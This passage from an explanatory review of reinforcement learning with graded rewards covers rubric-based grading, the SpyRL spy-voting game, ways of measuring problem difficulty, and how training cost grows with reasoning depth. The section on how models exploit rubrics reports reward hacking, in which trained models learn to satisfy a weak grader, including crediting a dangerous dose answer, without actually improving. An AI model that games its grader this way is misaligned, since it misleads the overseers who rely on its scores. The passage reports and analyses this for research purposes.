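| **Reward** | **5.3 in total** | **0.19** | **0.32** |

The dangerous response scores higher, so training would reinforce it. A judge comparing the final doses with the reference would have ranked that response lower. Gunjal and colleagues' alternative is to show the grader the rubric and ask for one overall rating from 1 to 10. This worked better on the whole than adding up fixed weights.

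They trained Qwen2.5-7B using rubrics and, for comparison, using an overall rating given without a rubric. The best rubric method brought relative gains of up to 31% (1.31 times the baseline score) on HealthBench, 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4o-mini graded both the training attempts and the HealthBench answers, which may have inflated the HealthBench gain.

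Much of the advantage comes from the reference answers. In a further experiment, tested on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, training on plain ratings gave a score of 23.9%, which rose to 31.7% when the grader could see a reference answer. Training on rubrics gave 35.9% when the rubrics were written from references and 32.0% when they were written without them. Rubrics written by people did about as well as the best automatic ones, at 34.8%.

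### How models exploit rubrics

Experiments have found that models learn to satisfy the grader without writing better answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and compared the grader's verdicts with those of three much stronger models. In medicine, of the criteria that the grader had just started to credit, all three stronger models judged 39% (by weight) unmet early in training and 65% by the end. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

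In about a third of the errors, a criterion had two parts and the response met only one. For example, a grader that credited the fourth criterion in the table for the sum of 780, despite the missing lower dose, would raise the dangerous response's score from 0.32 to 0.45.

A better grader cannot fix a rubric that leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B against the original model. The three strong judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% went to checking facts or penalising unwanted content.

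That imbalance is a plausible cause, since it is easier to list what an answer should contain than every way it could go wrong. But Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing it would help, and adding automatic warnings about common mistakes may not be enough. When Gunjal and colleagues removed these warnings from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, ignored a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step to make the rubric a less predictable target. The judge scores all attempts at a question on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. When training on science questions used all the criteria, a strong judge's score for Qwen3-8B peaked at 67.5% near step 200, then fell by 21.5 points by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising. Dropping about half the criteria reduced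 the fall to 16.4 points, from a peak of 69.8%. Stopping near the peak would have helped far more, but finding the peak requires regular checks by a stronger judge, and the one they used cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

Other researchers change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights the criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

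### Building the task around a hidden fact

In *From RLVR to RLSVR*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) turn an open-ended task into a game with an exact answer, an approach they call reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR). The software first chooses a secret fact and records it. It then prepares one or more versions of the input that depend on the secret, and the model does the original task on each. The model then has to work out the secret from the results, and a program compares its guess with the record.

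In SpyRL's game for summarizing government reports, five copies of the model each write a summary. Four of them, the civilians, see the whole report, but the fifth, the spy, sees a version with 20% of the text missing. Every player then reads all five summaries and votes for the likely spy. The developer supplies only the documents and a way to remove text from them.

A voter earns 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise. The writers' rewards depend on the votes they receive. With the game's two adjustable settings at 1, the formulas are:

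spy's reward = −(spy's votes − average civilian's votes)

civilian's reward = (spy's votes − average civilian's votes)/4 − (own votes − average civilian's votes)

Suppose the spy gets 3 votes, one civilian gets 2 and the other three get none. The civilians average 0.5 votes, so the spy's reward is −2.5. The civilian with 2 votes gets 2.5/4 − 1.5 ≈ −0.88, and each of the others gets 2.5/4 + 0.5 ≈ +1.13. The rewards add up to zero, so one writer's reward can rise only if another's falls.

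Only the voters' reward comes from the recorded fact. The writers' reward depends on the voters' opinions, and Wang and colleagues label that reward non-verifiable in their description of the algorithm. SpyRL therefore still contains a model judge, but one that keeps training against exact answers. This continued training seems to matter, since in a version of the game for mathematics, Qwen3-4B rose from 68.2% to 79.5% on the MATH-500 benchmark, but only to 72.3% when the voters stopped learning.

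GPT-4o preferred Qwen3-8B trained with SpyRL to the untrained model in 75.4% of comparisons on summaries and 77.3% on creative writing. Ten PhD students also strongly preferred the stories of a smaller trained model to those of its untrained version. SpyRL beat two earlier methods in which models train on problems they set themselves, but those were designed for tasks with checkable answers. In a tougher comparison, SpyRL nearly tied with a model trained on rubric grades from GPT-4o, winning 48.9% of comparisons on one writing benchmark and 48.2% on another, and it avoided about $900 in grading costs. GPT-4o also judged these comparisons and may have favoured the model trained on its own grades.

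The game rewards good writing only where missing information makes a text worse in ways that the voters notice. A dull but complete summary, for example, might attract no votes. Training also has to correct for the spy having a harder job than the civilians. Without this correction, Qwen3-4B's average on seven reasoning benchmarks fell from 41.4% to 37.5%, but with it the average rose to 50.4%.

### Is "verifiable" a matter of degree?

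Gunjal and colleagues point out that an exact check is a rubric with one criterion, which suggests that exact checks and rubrics lie on a continuum. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which using exact checks for some questions and rubrics for others did better than using either alone.

Checks differ in how often they are right and in how much of a good answer they cover. Both depend on the checker as well as the task. In Yu and colleagues' test, rules scored correct answers above wrong ones 95% of the time in mathematics but only 61% of the time on general questions. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with the stronger judges on 82.9% of verdicts about medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%. Lean's checks are almost never wrong, but they don't cover whether the problem was translated into Lean correctly.

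Verifiability is therefore a matter of degree, but a single accuracy figure can be misleading. Mahmoud and colleagues measured those agreement rates on answers from a model that had not yet been trained against the grader. Training then rewards any wrong answer the grader accepts, so a grader that is right 83% of the time at the start can become much less reliable later.

### Tasks that are hard to repeat

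Even a perfect check isn't enough if the model cannot practise the task many times. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (June 2026) that "grindability is just as important as verifiability". A task is grindable if developers can run many attempts in parallel, from the same starting point, in a simulator that behaves the same way every time.

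Patel's main example is computer use. Checking whether an agent has ordered the right item from a website is easy, yet progress has been slower than in programming. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand agents that tried the same checkout. Developers can build copies of popular websites, though Patel says this still takes a lot of labour. They cannot copy a court case or a new business, and the results of these may also take months or years to arrive.

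The argument applies to GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. Developers can use a rubric to score thousands of written answers about the man with acidic blood, but a doctor can't treat him 16 times from the same starting condition and compare the results.

Computer use is weaker evidence than businesses and trials, because Patel also mentions other possible causes, including a shortage of good training data with images and video. Software that builds environments automatically, like Meituan's, is also making more computer tasks repeatable, and Patel expects rapid progress once AI can build accurate copies of applications. How much AI is limited by work that nobody can simulate depends on whether skills practised in simulators carry over to that work, which Patel calls an open empirical question.

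## How do studies define the difficulty of a problem?

Researchers measure difficulty by asking people how hard a problem is, by counting how often a model fails, or by using a property of the problem itself, such as its size or the number of steps in its solution. These measures often give different results. A puzzle with billions of possible arrangements can be easy, and one model can fail a problem that another always solves, so a finding about "hard problems" depends on which measure the researchers used.

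### Labels from people

Every problem in MATH has a difficulty level from 1 to 5. Another common scale, from Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), an American organisation for mathematics students, is based on the kind of contest a problem would suit. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) notes that human labels are costly to collect in large numbers and mainly reflect what people find hard.

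The problems that are hard for models can differ from those that are hard for people. *RIDE* (2025) compared AoPS difficulty ratings with the accuracy of 35 models on 2,000 questions and found a discrepancy. A problem may be rated as hard because few students know the theorem it needs, but that theorem probably appears many times in a model's training data.

Some developers save money by having a language model rate the problems. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) tested this on questions from a large reading and writing exam. All the models had trouble labeling the hard questions, and GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. A capable model may be bad at predicting which questions others will get wrong because it can answer most of them easily. The result may not apply to mathematics, where a rater can also use the number of steps in a solution.

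### Pass rates

RLVR studies often measure a problem's difficulty by its pass rate, because the pass rate predicts whether a group of rollouts will contain both successes and failures. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) defines difficulty as the chance that a given model fails a problem, but counts only problems that pass a check for clarity and logical coherence. Without this check, a question with no right answer would be rated the hardest, because a model would always fail it.

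A problem's pass rate depends on the model attempting it. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, concludes that a problem's value for training depends on the problem, the model, and how much the model may write. On 47 hard competition problems, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was right in 1.5% of attempts with a limit of about 16,000 tokens, and in 16.2% with twice that limit.

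*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) measures a problem's difficulty by how much reasoning a model needs instead of how often it succeeds. The researchers cut the model's reasoning off after each line and have it answer from what it has written so far. The difficulty is the number of lines the model has written when it first answers correctly. If a model reaches the right answer after 5 lines and then spends 40 more checking it, the difficulty is 5. This avoids counting unnecessary work, but a lucky guess after one line would make a hard problem look easy.

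### Guru's filter

Cheng and colleagues used pass rates to choose the final problems for Guru. A weak model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a strong one, Qwen3-30B, each attempted every remaining problem 16 times. The researchers dropped a problem if any of the following was true:

- **The weak model solved it at least 15 times.** Such a problem has little left to teach. At a pass rate of 15/16, about 60% of groups of 8 rollouts would be entirely correct and so contribute nothing to GRPO's update.
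- **The strong model never solved it.** The problem may be too hard, but it may also be ambiguous, need a calculator or other tool, or have a wrong answer key. If the stored answer to the lottery problem from the 2024 AIME were 115 instead of 116, a model that solved it perfectly would fail all 16 times.
- **The weak model solved it more often than the strong one.** Cheng and colleagues found that this often pointed to a wrong stored answer. They suspect that the weak model had seen the faulty question and answer in earlier training and memorised them. Rewarding it for repeating the mistake would reinforce the mistake.

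The researchers added stricter rules for mathematics and science. Mathematics problems were plentiful and the models were already good at them, so the researchers also dropped any that the strong model solved at least 12 times if its lead over the weak model was 6 or less. For example, they would drop a problem that the weak model solved 8 times and the strong model solved 13 times. In science, the strong model had to solve a problem at least 8 more times than the weak one. The full filter removed 56% of the problems that had reached this stage, including 89% of the science questions but only 24% of the programming problems.

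These rules also remove some sound problems by chance. If the strong model's true pass rate is 10%, it will fail all 16 attempts about 19% of the time. If both models have a true pass rate of 50%, the weak one will score higher about 43% of the time, and the filter will flag the problem as suspicious. Losing some good problems in order to remove wrong answer keys is probably reasonable when a corpus has plenty to spare. It is less reasonable for anyone who wants the hardest problems, because a faulty problem and a very hard one can both have a pass rate of zero.

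### How many attempts a pass rate needs

In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) examined how much difficulty labels change when researchers measure difficulty again. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 1,023 MATH problems and called a problem difficult if its pass rate was 10% or less. They compared lists of difficult problems from separate sets of attempts by the same model, and measured agreement as the number of problems on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

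With 8 attempts per problem, the expected agreement was 0.63, meaning that two lists of 100 problems would have about 77 in common. Agreement rose to 0.73 with 16 attempts, the number Guru used, and to 0.88 with 128. Reaching 0.90 would take about 242 attempts, according to a projection beyond the measured range. Most of the disagreement came from problems close to the threshold. With 8 attempts, a problem counts as difficult only if the model never solves it, but the model will fail all 8 attempts about 27% of the time on a problem with a true pass rate of 15%.

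The figures depend on the model, the problems and the threshold, so they don't directly give the error rate of Guru's filter. But gpt-oss-120b, a far larger model, had similarly unstable results in *MagicBeanStalk*. When given 8 more attempts at each of about 1,250 problems it had failed 8 times out of 8, it solved 9.5% of them at least once.

Noisy difficulty labels may do little harm to training. Chakma and colleagues compared models trained after removing one of two sets of difficult problems. One set contained more than five times as much usable training signal as the other, but the models differed by less than one percentage point on held-out problems. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of that size. Noise matters more for claims about particular problems, such as the claim that a model cannot learn them.

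### Steps, operations and size

Structural measures describe the problem without running a model on it. The simplest is the number of operations. For example, (1 + 2) + (3 + 4) and ((1 + 2) + 3) + 4 both contain three additions. Reasoning depth counts only steps that must follow one another. The first sum has a depth of 2, because 1 + 2 and 3 + 4 don't depend on each other, and the second has a depth of 3. Similarly, proof depth in logic counts the inferences on the longest path from the premises to the conclusion.

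Programs that generate problems, such as Reasoning Gym's, can set these numbers directly. But Stojanovski and colleagues found that the same change can affect models very differently. Moving from easy to hard settings lowered accuracy on geometry by 33.1 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 11.8 for DeepSeek-R1. On algorithms, the two models lost about the same amount.

Depth also doesn't measure expressiveness (the range of logical operators a problem may use) or environment complexity (the irrelevant or interacting material around the necessary steps), so researchers who study how much training models need vary these separately.

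Studies usually measure the difficulty of a satisfiability problem by its numbers of variables and clauses. Each variable is true or false, and each clause is a condition such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find values that satisfy every clause. *SATURN* (2025) describes a set of training problems as (3, 5, 13), which means three variables per clause, five variables in total and 13 clauses. Five variables allow 2^5 = 32 combinations, and each clause rules out 4 of them. The 13 clauses can still leave a solution because some rule out the same combinations.

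In *SATURN*'s most successful schedule, training moved from problems with 13 clauses to problems with 15. Adding clauses usually leaves fewer solutions, but it doesn't always make a problem harder, because a very large number of clauses can force the values of variables one after another or quickly expose a contradiction. Large random problems with three variables per clause are typically hardest for solvers at around 4.3 clauses per variable and easier at higher or lower ratios.

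### The size of a logic-grid puzzle

Size can be a misleading measure of difficulty for logic-grid puzzles, also called zebra puzzles. Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) generated 1,000 of these puzzles for *ZebraLogic*. Each puzzle has N houses in a row and M attributes, such as the occupants' names, drinks and hobbies, and no two houses share a value for any attribute.

In a puzzle with N houses and M attributes, the values of one attribute can go into the houses in N! orders, where N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. The order of the names doesn't restrict the order of the drinks, so before any clues there are (N!)^M arrangements. With 3 houses and 3 attributes, that is 6^3 = 216. With 5 houses and 5 attributes, it is 120^5, or about 25 billion.

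One of Lin and colleagues' puzzles has three houses, and the people in them are Arnold, Eric and Peter. They drink milk, water and tea, and their hobbies are cooking, photography and gardening. There are six clues:

1. Arnold is not in the first house.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer is not in the first house.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
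6. The milk drinker is not in the second house.

The milk drinker has a neighbour on the left (clue 4), so cannot be in the first house, and clue 6 rules out the second. The milk drinker is therefore Eric, in the third house, and the cook is in the second. Arnold, who drinks water, cannot be in the first house or in Eric's, so he is in the second. That leaves Peter, who drinks tea, in the first. The photographer is not in the first house, and the cook is in the second, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener. The puzzle can be solved without guessing or searching through the 216 arrangements.

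The clues can make a much larger puzzle just as simple. Suppose a puzzle with 5 houses and 5 attributes has 20 clues like "the tea drinker lives in house 3", four for each attribute. The solver copies down 20 values and fills in the remaining five by elimination. All 20 clues are necessary, since removing any one leaves two possible solutions. The puzzle has 25 billion possible arrangements before any clues are applied, and the formula gives it the same difficulty as one whose clues are all about who lives next to whom.

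On average, however, larger puzzles are harder. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36.2% of the *ZebraLogic* puzzles overall, but 1.0% of those with at least 10 billion arrangements. Newer models are far more capable, and researchers have responded partly by making the puzzles larger. *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) still groups puzzles using the same formula, but adds two groups for puzzles larger than any in *ZebraLogic*.

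### Solver effort

To measure how much searching a puzzle requires, Lin and colleagues gave each one to Z3, a general-purpose solver. Z3 assigns a value, works out what follows and goes back if it reaches a contradiction, which it records as a conflict. They ran Z3 32 times on each puzzle and averaged the number of conflicts. A puzzle with no conflicts can usually be solved by working forward from the clues, as in the example above. Most of the models they tested struggled with puzzles that had more than 20 conflicts.

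Unlike the number of possible arrangements, the number of conflicts Z3 encounters depends on the clues. But it also depends on how Z3 searches, and another solver might struggle with different puzzles. A puzzle that causes no conflicts can still require dozens of deductions, any of which a language model could get wrong.

### VeriLogic's measure of logical complexity

Other studies combine several features of a problem into one score. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to check a model's proofs while training it on logic questions whose answers are true, false or unknown. To see how the trained models cope with harder questions, it sorts test problems into eight groups by the Logical Complexity Metric (LoCM), which comes from *Logical Phase Transitions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

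To calculate it, researchers first translate the problem into formal logic. They then count the logical operators, multiply each count by a weight, add 2 for every inference step and take the square root:

LoCM = √(weighted number of operators + 2 × number of steps)

| Operator | Weight |
|---|---|
| And, or | 1 |
| Not, for all, there exists | 2 |
| If … then, if and only if | 3 |
| Either … or, but not both | 3.5 |

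Suppose that if the cat is asleep, it is either on the bed or on the chair, but not both. The cat is asleep and on the bed. Is it on the chair? The rule contains one "if … then" and one "either … or", which together add 6.5 to the formula. The solution takes two steps, concluding that the cat is in exactly one of the two places and then ruling out the chair, and these add 4. The score is √(6.5 + 4) ≈ 3.2. Including an irrelevant rule that the street is wet if it is raining would add another 3 and raise the score to about 3.7, although the solution would be the same. LoCM therefore combines depth, expressiveness and irrelevant material in one score, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a model to fail.

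The weights also depend partly on models' results, because Zhang and colleagues tried many combinations and chose one whose scores correlated well with model accuracy on a separate set of problems. The final correlation was −0.40, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse relationship between complexity and accuracy. Without the square root it was −0.39, compared with −0.37 for the number of steps alone, so counting operators added very little.

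LoCM measures more than the length of the text. Among problems with 14 to 17 premises, accuracy fell from 77.8% in the lowest range of LoCM scores to 49.6% in the highest. Zhang and colleagues still describe it as a measure of relative difficulty, because the score at which accuracy dropped sharply varied between models.

### Chains of problems and interactions

Researchers can also chain problems together, so that each one needs the answer to the one before, and measure difficulty by the length of the chain. Longer chains are harder even when each problem is easy, because the model has more chances to make a mistake. If a model solves each problem 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete a chain of five about 59% of the time.

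For an agent, each link may involve an interaction with its environment. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses questions such as what nationality a film's director is. The agent must search for the director's name before it can search for the nationality. Other questions ask the agent to compare two things, which it can look up in either order. Both kinds need two searches, but only the director question is a chain of length 2.

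PASS@(k,T) extends pass@k by measuring the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each may use up to T interactions. With T = 0 and no tools, it is ordinary pass@k. An agent limited to one search cannot look up both the director and the nationality, however many attempts it gets. Researchers can increase T until further interactions barely help, and treat that value as the number the agent needs. For comparison questions, this number was 2. It can vary between models, because one that already knows who directed the film can skip the first search.

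### Why two models can rank problems differently

A model that makes few errors in long solutions but seldom revises its first guess might solve the large puzzle with 20 direct clues and fail a small one that requires trial and error. Another model that readily tries alternatives but loses its place in long solutions might do worse on the large puzzle. Both difficulty rankings are valid because the puzzles demand different skills and the models have different strengths.

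Zhang and colleagues divided their problems into nine groups by LoCM, and which of two groups was harder depended on the model. Qwen3-4B answered 34.9% correctly in the fourth group and 52.5% in the more complex sixth group, while Qwen3-8B answered 62.9% correctly in the fourth and 39.7% in the sixth. Guessing would give about 33%, so Qwen3-4B was barely above chance on the fourth group. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the reversal.

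Item response theory, a statistical method from exam design, estimates the difficulty of each problem and the ability of each test taker from a record of who solved what. *RIDE* applies it to the answers of 35 models. In the simplest version, the chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so the problems have the same order of difficulty for every model. This single scale cannot represent differences in which problems each model finds hard. The resulting average is useful for choosing a benchmark, but a developer about to train one model needs that model's own pass rates.

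### Comparing the measures

The table shows whether each measure depends on the model, whether a generator can set it in advance, and whether it distinguishes a long solution from a hard search.

| Measure | Depends on the model? | Can a generator set it? | Separates length from search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | No, but depends on the raters | No | No |
| Pass rate | Yes | Only by testing and filtering | No |
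| Shortest reasoning that works | Yes | Only by testing and filtering | No |
| Number of operations | No | Yes | Measures length only |
| Proof depth or chain length | No | Yes | Measures length only |
| Arrangements, or variables and clauses | No | Yes | No |
| Solver conflicts | No, but depends on the solver | Only by testing and filtering | Measures search only |
| LoCM | Only through its weights | Yes | No |
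| Interactions needed | Yes, if measured on an agent | Yes, if the task fixes the route | No |

No single measure shows whether a problem is hard because its solution is long or because the solution takes a lot of searching to find, but depth and solver conflicts together can. A puzzle with 20 direct clues has many values to fill in and no conflicts, while a small puzzle may have a short solution that is hard to find. A model might solve both 30% of the time, so they would look equally suitable for training even though they exercise different skills. Developers who use a generator can set the structure first and then check the pass rate. With old exam questions, they usually have only the pass rate and a human difficulty label.

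The feature that seems to matter most for difficulty can depend on which problems a study includes. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) tested agents in small worlds with gates and switches. Across all 150 attempts, the length of the shortest solution was the best predictor of progress, explaining 17% of the variation, while the number of gates explained 12%. Among the 69 attempts at tasks that needed no more than 45 actions, the number of gates explained 26% and the length of the shortest solution only 1%.

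## How does training cost grow with reasoning depth?

Deeper problems take more training to learn, and how much more depends on the logic they use. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* using ScaleLogic, a program that generates logic problems and lets researchers set depth and expressiveness separately. When the problems used only "if-then" rules, doubling the depth roughly doubled the number of training steps a model needed. When the rules could also contain "and", "not", "or" and "for all", doubling the depth multiplied the number of steps by about six.

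### How ScaleLogic builds a problem

The program works backwards from a conclusion. It might start with "Alice is famous" and add a rule that would prove it, such as "if Alice is loud, she is famous". It then adds a rule that would prove "Alice is loud", and continues until the proof reaches the chosen depth. The statements left unproved become the given facts. Each new rule introduces properties that appear nowhere else, so there is only one way to prove the conclusion.

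The program builds four such proofs. It leaves one intact and breaks each of the others by removing a fact or rule picked at random. In the logics with "not", it may instead reverse part of a fact or rule, for example by changing "Alice is loud" to "Alice is not loud". The model sees everything that remains, in random order, and must name the one conclusion that still follows. Here is a small problem of depth 2, with the facts and rules sorted to make it easier to read:

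- **Facts:** Alice is young. Alice is neat. Alice is kind.
- **Rules:** If Alice is young, she is loud. If she is loud, she is famous. If she is tall, she is calm. If she is calm, she is brave. If she is busy, she is rich. If she is kind, she is shy.
- **Candidates:** Alice is brave. Alice is famous. Alice is rich. Alice is wise.

Alice is young, so she is loud, so she is famous. She would be brave if she were tall, but we aren't told that she is tall. The rule that would make her busy is also missing, so she can't be shown to be rich. No rule leads to "wise".

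That last candidate is easy to reject, so the program also adds as many as five distracting rules. One might be "if Alice is lucky, she is wise", when nothing establishes that she is lucky. The real problems use random five-letter strings instead of words like "famous", which stops the model from using what it knows about the world. Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 problems from every configuration with the solver Z3 and found no errors in the answer key.

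### Five logics and their exponents

Each logic includes everything in the ones above it in the table. The exponents and doubling costs come from the experiment described below.

| Logic | A rule it allows | Greatest depth trained | Exponent γ | Steps needed when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If-then only | If Alice is young, she is loud | 96 | 1.05 | 2.1 times |
| Adds "and" | If Alice is young and tall, she is loud | 28 | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
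| Adds "not" | If Alice is young, she is not shy | 28 | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| Adds "or" | If Alice is young, she is loud or busy | 20 | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| Adds "for all" | Anyone who is young is loud | 14 | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

"Or" complicates the backward construction, because a rule that makes Alice loud or busy doesn't prove that she is loud. The program has to add either the fact that she is not busy or a rule that leads from "busy" to the same later conclusion. In the "for all" logic, a problem involves two people, and the same rule can apply to both.

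Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each logic and depth, with the model's thinking mode (a setting for long reasoning) switched off. They used DAPO's version of GRPO, with 256 problems per training step and 8 attempts at each. For a maximum depth D, the problems had depths from 1 to D in equal shares. T is the number of training steps the model needed to answer 90% of new problems from the same configuration correctly. In all five logics, the results closely followed a power law:

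T = a × D^γ

Here a is a constant for each logic, and the exponent γ determines how fast the cost grows. Doubling D multiplies T by 2^γ, which is about 2.1 when γ is 1.05 and 6.1 when it is 2.60.

The individual runs show the same pattern. With if-then rules alone, the model needed 20 steps at depth 24, 40 at depth 48 and 80 at depth 96. With all the operators, it needed 98 steps at depth 8 and 414 at depth 14, compared with the formula's prediction of about 420 based on the depth-8 result. At depth 14, the model needed 32 steps for the logic with "and", 42 after "not" was added, and 145 after "or" was added as well.

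A power law also fitted better than an exponential curve, in which each extra level of depth would multiply the training cost by the same factor. The exponents were in the same order with Qwen3-8B, ranging from 0.99 to 2.53. In a partial test on Mistral's Ministral 3 3B, the exponents for the first three logics were 0.87, 1.37 and 1.39.

The extra training steps seem to come from the reasoning that the operators require rather than from longer prompts. The if-then problems at depth 96 had prompts of about 3,000 tokens and took 80 steps to learn, while the "for all" problems at depth 8 had prompts of 744 tokens and took 98 steps. Wang and colleagues also lengthened the if-then rules with phrases that don't change their meaning, such as "and True" and "or False", and the exponent hardly changed.

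The 90% target is a weak test of the deepest problems because it covers a mix of depths. With a maximum depth of 14, a model that was perfect up to depth 12 and guessed on the two deepest levels would score about 89%. T is therefore closer to the amount of training needed to learn most of the range than to the amount needed to master problems of depth D.

Wang and colleagues used a theorem prover to check whether the outcome reward had produced sound reasoning in 1,768 correct attempts by a model trained on "for all" problems to depth 8. Of the statements in those attempts, 94.6% followed from the given facts and rules. In 89.4% of the attempts, the final answer followed from what the model had already written.

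### Steps, tokens and computation

Wang and colleagues call T "training compute" in their abstract, but T is the number of training steps, and each step takes more compute when the problems are deeper because both the prompts and the model's answers get longer. On "for all" problems of depth up to 8, the average answer grew from about 1,700 tokens to 5,600 during training.

An appendix repeats the analysis with other measures of training compute. When compute is measured in arithmetic operations, the exponents range from 1.44 to 3.12, so doubling the depth takes about 2.7 times as many operations in the simplest logic and 8.7 times as many in the richest. When it is measured in processor hours, the exponents range from 1.38 to 3.09. The power law still fits, but the difference between the logics with and without "not" disappears.

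The number of training steps grows more slowly with the number of candidate conclusions than with depth. In the richest logic at depth 8, it grew with the number of candidates to the power of 1.41, so doubling the candidates required about 2.7 times as many steps.

### Easy problems first

The exponents above come from training on all depths at once. In the logic with "and", Wang and colleagues compared this uniform schedule with two others, running each three times per depth. One, a curriculum, started with depths up to 8 and added four more levels whenever recent training accuracy reached 70%. The other used only problems of the maximum depth.

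The exponent was 1.33 with the curriculum, 1.70 with the uniform mix and 2.36 with only the hardest problems. Doubling the depth therefore took about 2.5, 3.2 and 5.1 times as many steps. In the richest logic, a curriculum lowered the exponent from 2.60 to 2.30. (A different experiment, covered in the next section, found no such advantage.)

With a curriculum, the models began to write long reasoning at a similar point in training, whatever the maximum depth. Under the other two schedules, both long reasoning and improvements in accuracy came later as the depth grew. The models may find it easier to learn a useful method on short proofs and then extend it, but Wang and colleagues didn't test that explanation directly.

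### Chains of ordinary problems

Curricula have also helped on more familiar material. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made long problems by chaining grade-school word problems from GSM8K, using each answer in the next problem. In their example, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes, which makes $10. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the money and gets $15 from her parents and $30 from her grandparents, so she still needs $5. That 5 becomes the number of pages in the letters James writes to two friends twice a week, for a total of 1,040 pages a year. The verifier checks only the last number, and any earlier mistake will usually make it wrong.

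Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained on single problems, then on chains of two, and so on up to chains of five. The table compares the percentage of new chains it solved with the results of three other ways of using the same amount of computation.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 35.1 | 20.1 | 6.7 | 3.6 |
| Single problems only | 86.8 | 37.1 | 21.4 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
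| All lengths mixed | 82.8 | 12.7 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Chains of five only | 82.7 | 43.4 | 20.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| Curriculum from one to five | 86.0 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 18.8 | 9.8 |

If the untrained model's errors were independent, it would solve 68.5% of two-problem chains (0.828²), but it solved only 35.1%. Solving long chains evidently requires something besides accuracy on each problem, such as keeping track of earlier results. This would explain why practising single problems hardly helped.

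Motwani and colleagues explain the curriculum's advantage mathematically. When the reward comes only at the end, the useful signal in an update is proportional to the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 33% of 5-step chains but only 1.2% of 20-step chains, so it needs about 28 times as many attempts on the 20-step chains for the same signal. The number needed grows exponentially with length. In a curriculum, the model masters the earlier steps first, so most attempts reach the new step, and the number of attempts needed per update grows only in proportion to the length.

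The proof assumes that each depth needs its own separate skill and that the model doesn't forget earlier ones. ScaleLogic's results only partly match the proof. Training on the hardest problems alone was much less efficient, but the training required still grew with depth as a power law. Perhaps a model that gets better at applying one rule gets better at every level of the proof. A model can also be rewarded for partial progress on a multiple-choice problem, since ruling out one of four candidates raises its chance of guessing correctly from 25% to 33%.

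The results for the uniform mix are harder to reconcile. It worked reasonably well in ScaleLogic, but in the *h1* experiment the model's score on chains fell from 35.1% before training to 12.7% after. Slow learning can't explain that drop, so something in the run probably went wrong, and that run's comparison of the mix with the curriculum deserves less weight.

Long chains may also be expensive to collect. Motwani and colleagues found that a training set with more short chains than long ones could work about as well as an even mix, but the model had to train on more tokens.

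*R-Horizon* (2025), a paper from Meituan, applies the idea to harder mathematics. It replaces a number in one problem with a value that depends on the answer to the previous problem. If the first answer is 116 and the next problem contains the number 10, the new version replaces the 10 with x, defined as the first answer minus 106. A response counts as correct only if every answer in the chain is right.

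DeepSeek-R1 solved 87.3% of problems from the 2025 AIME one at a time, but only 24.6% of chains of five. If its errors were independent, it would have solved about 51% of the chains. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking showed a much smaller gap on the 2024 AIME, where it solved 93.7% of single problems and 69.2% of chains, close to the 72% that independent errors would give.

The researchers then trained R1-Qwen-7B, a small model that had learned from R1's answers. Training on single problems barely raised its score on pairs of 2024 AIME problems, from 16.4% to 16.7%, while training on pairs raised it to 34.1%. Training on pairs also gave a higher score on single AIME problems, 65.4% compared with 57.9%. On chains of eight easier problems from MATH-500, the model scored 8.4% after training on single problems, 21.4% after pairs and 50.6% after chains of four.

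These runs rewarded only the last answer. When the researchers instead required both answers in a pair to be right, the average score on chains from four test sets rose from 36.5% to 40.2%, while scores on single problems barely changed.

### Performance beyond the training depth

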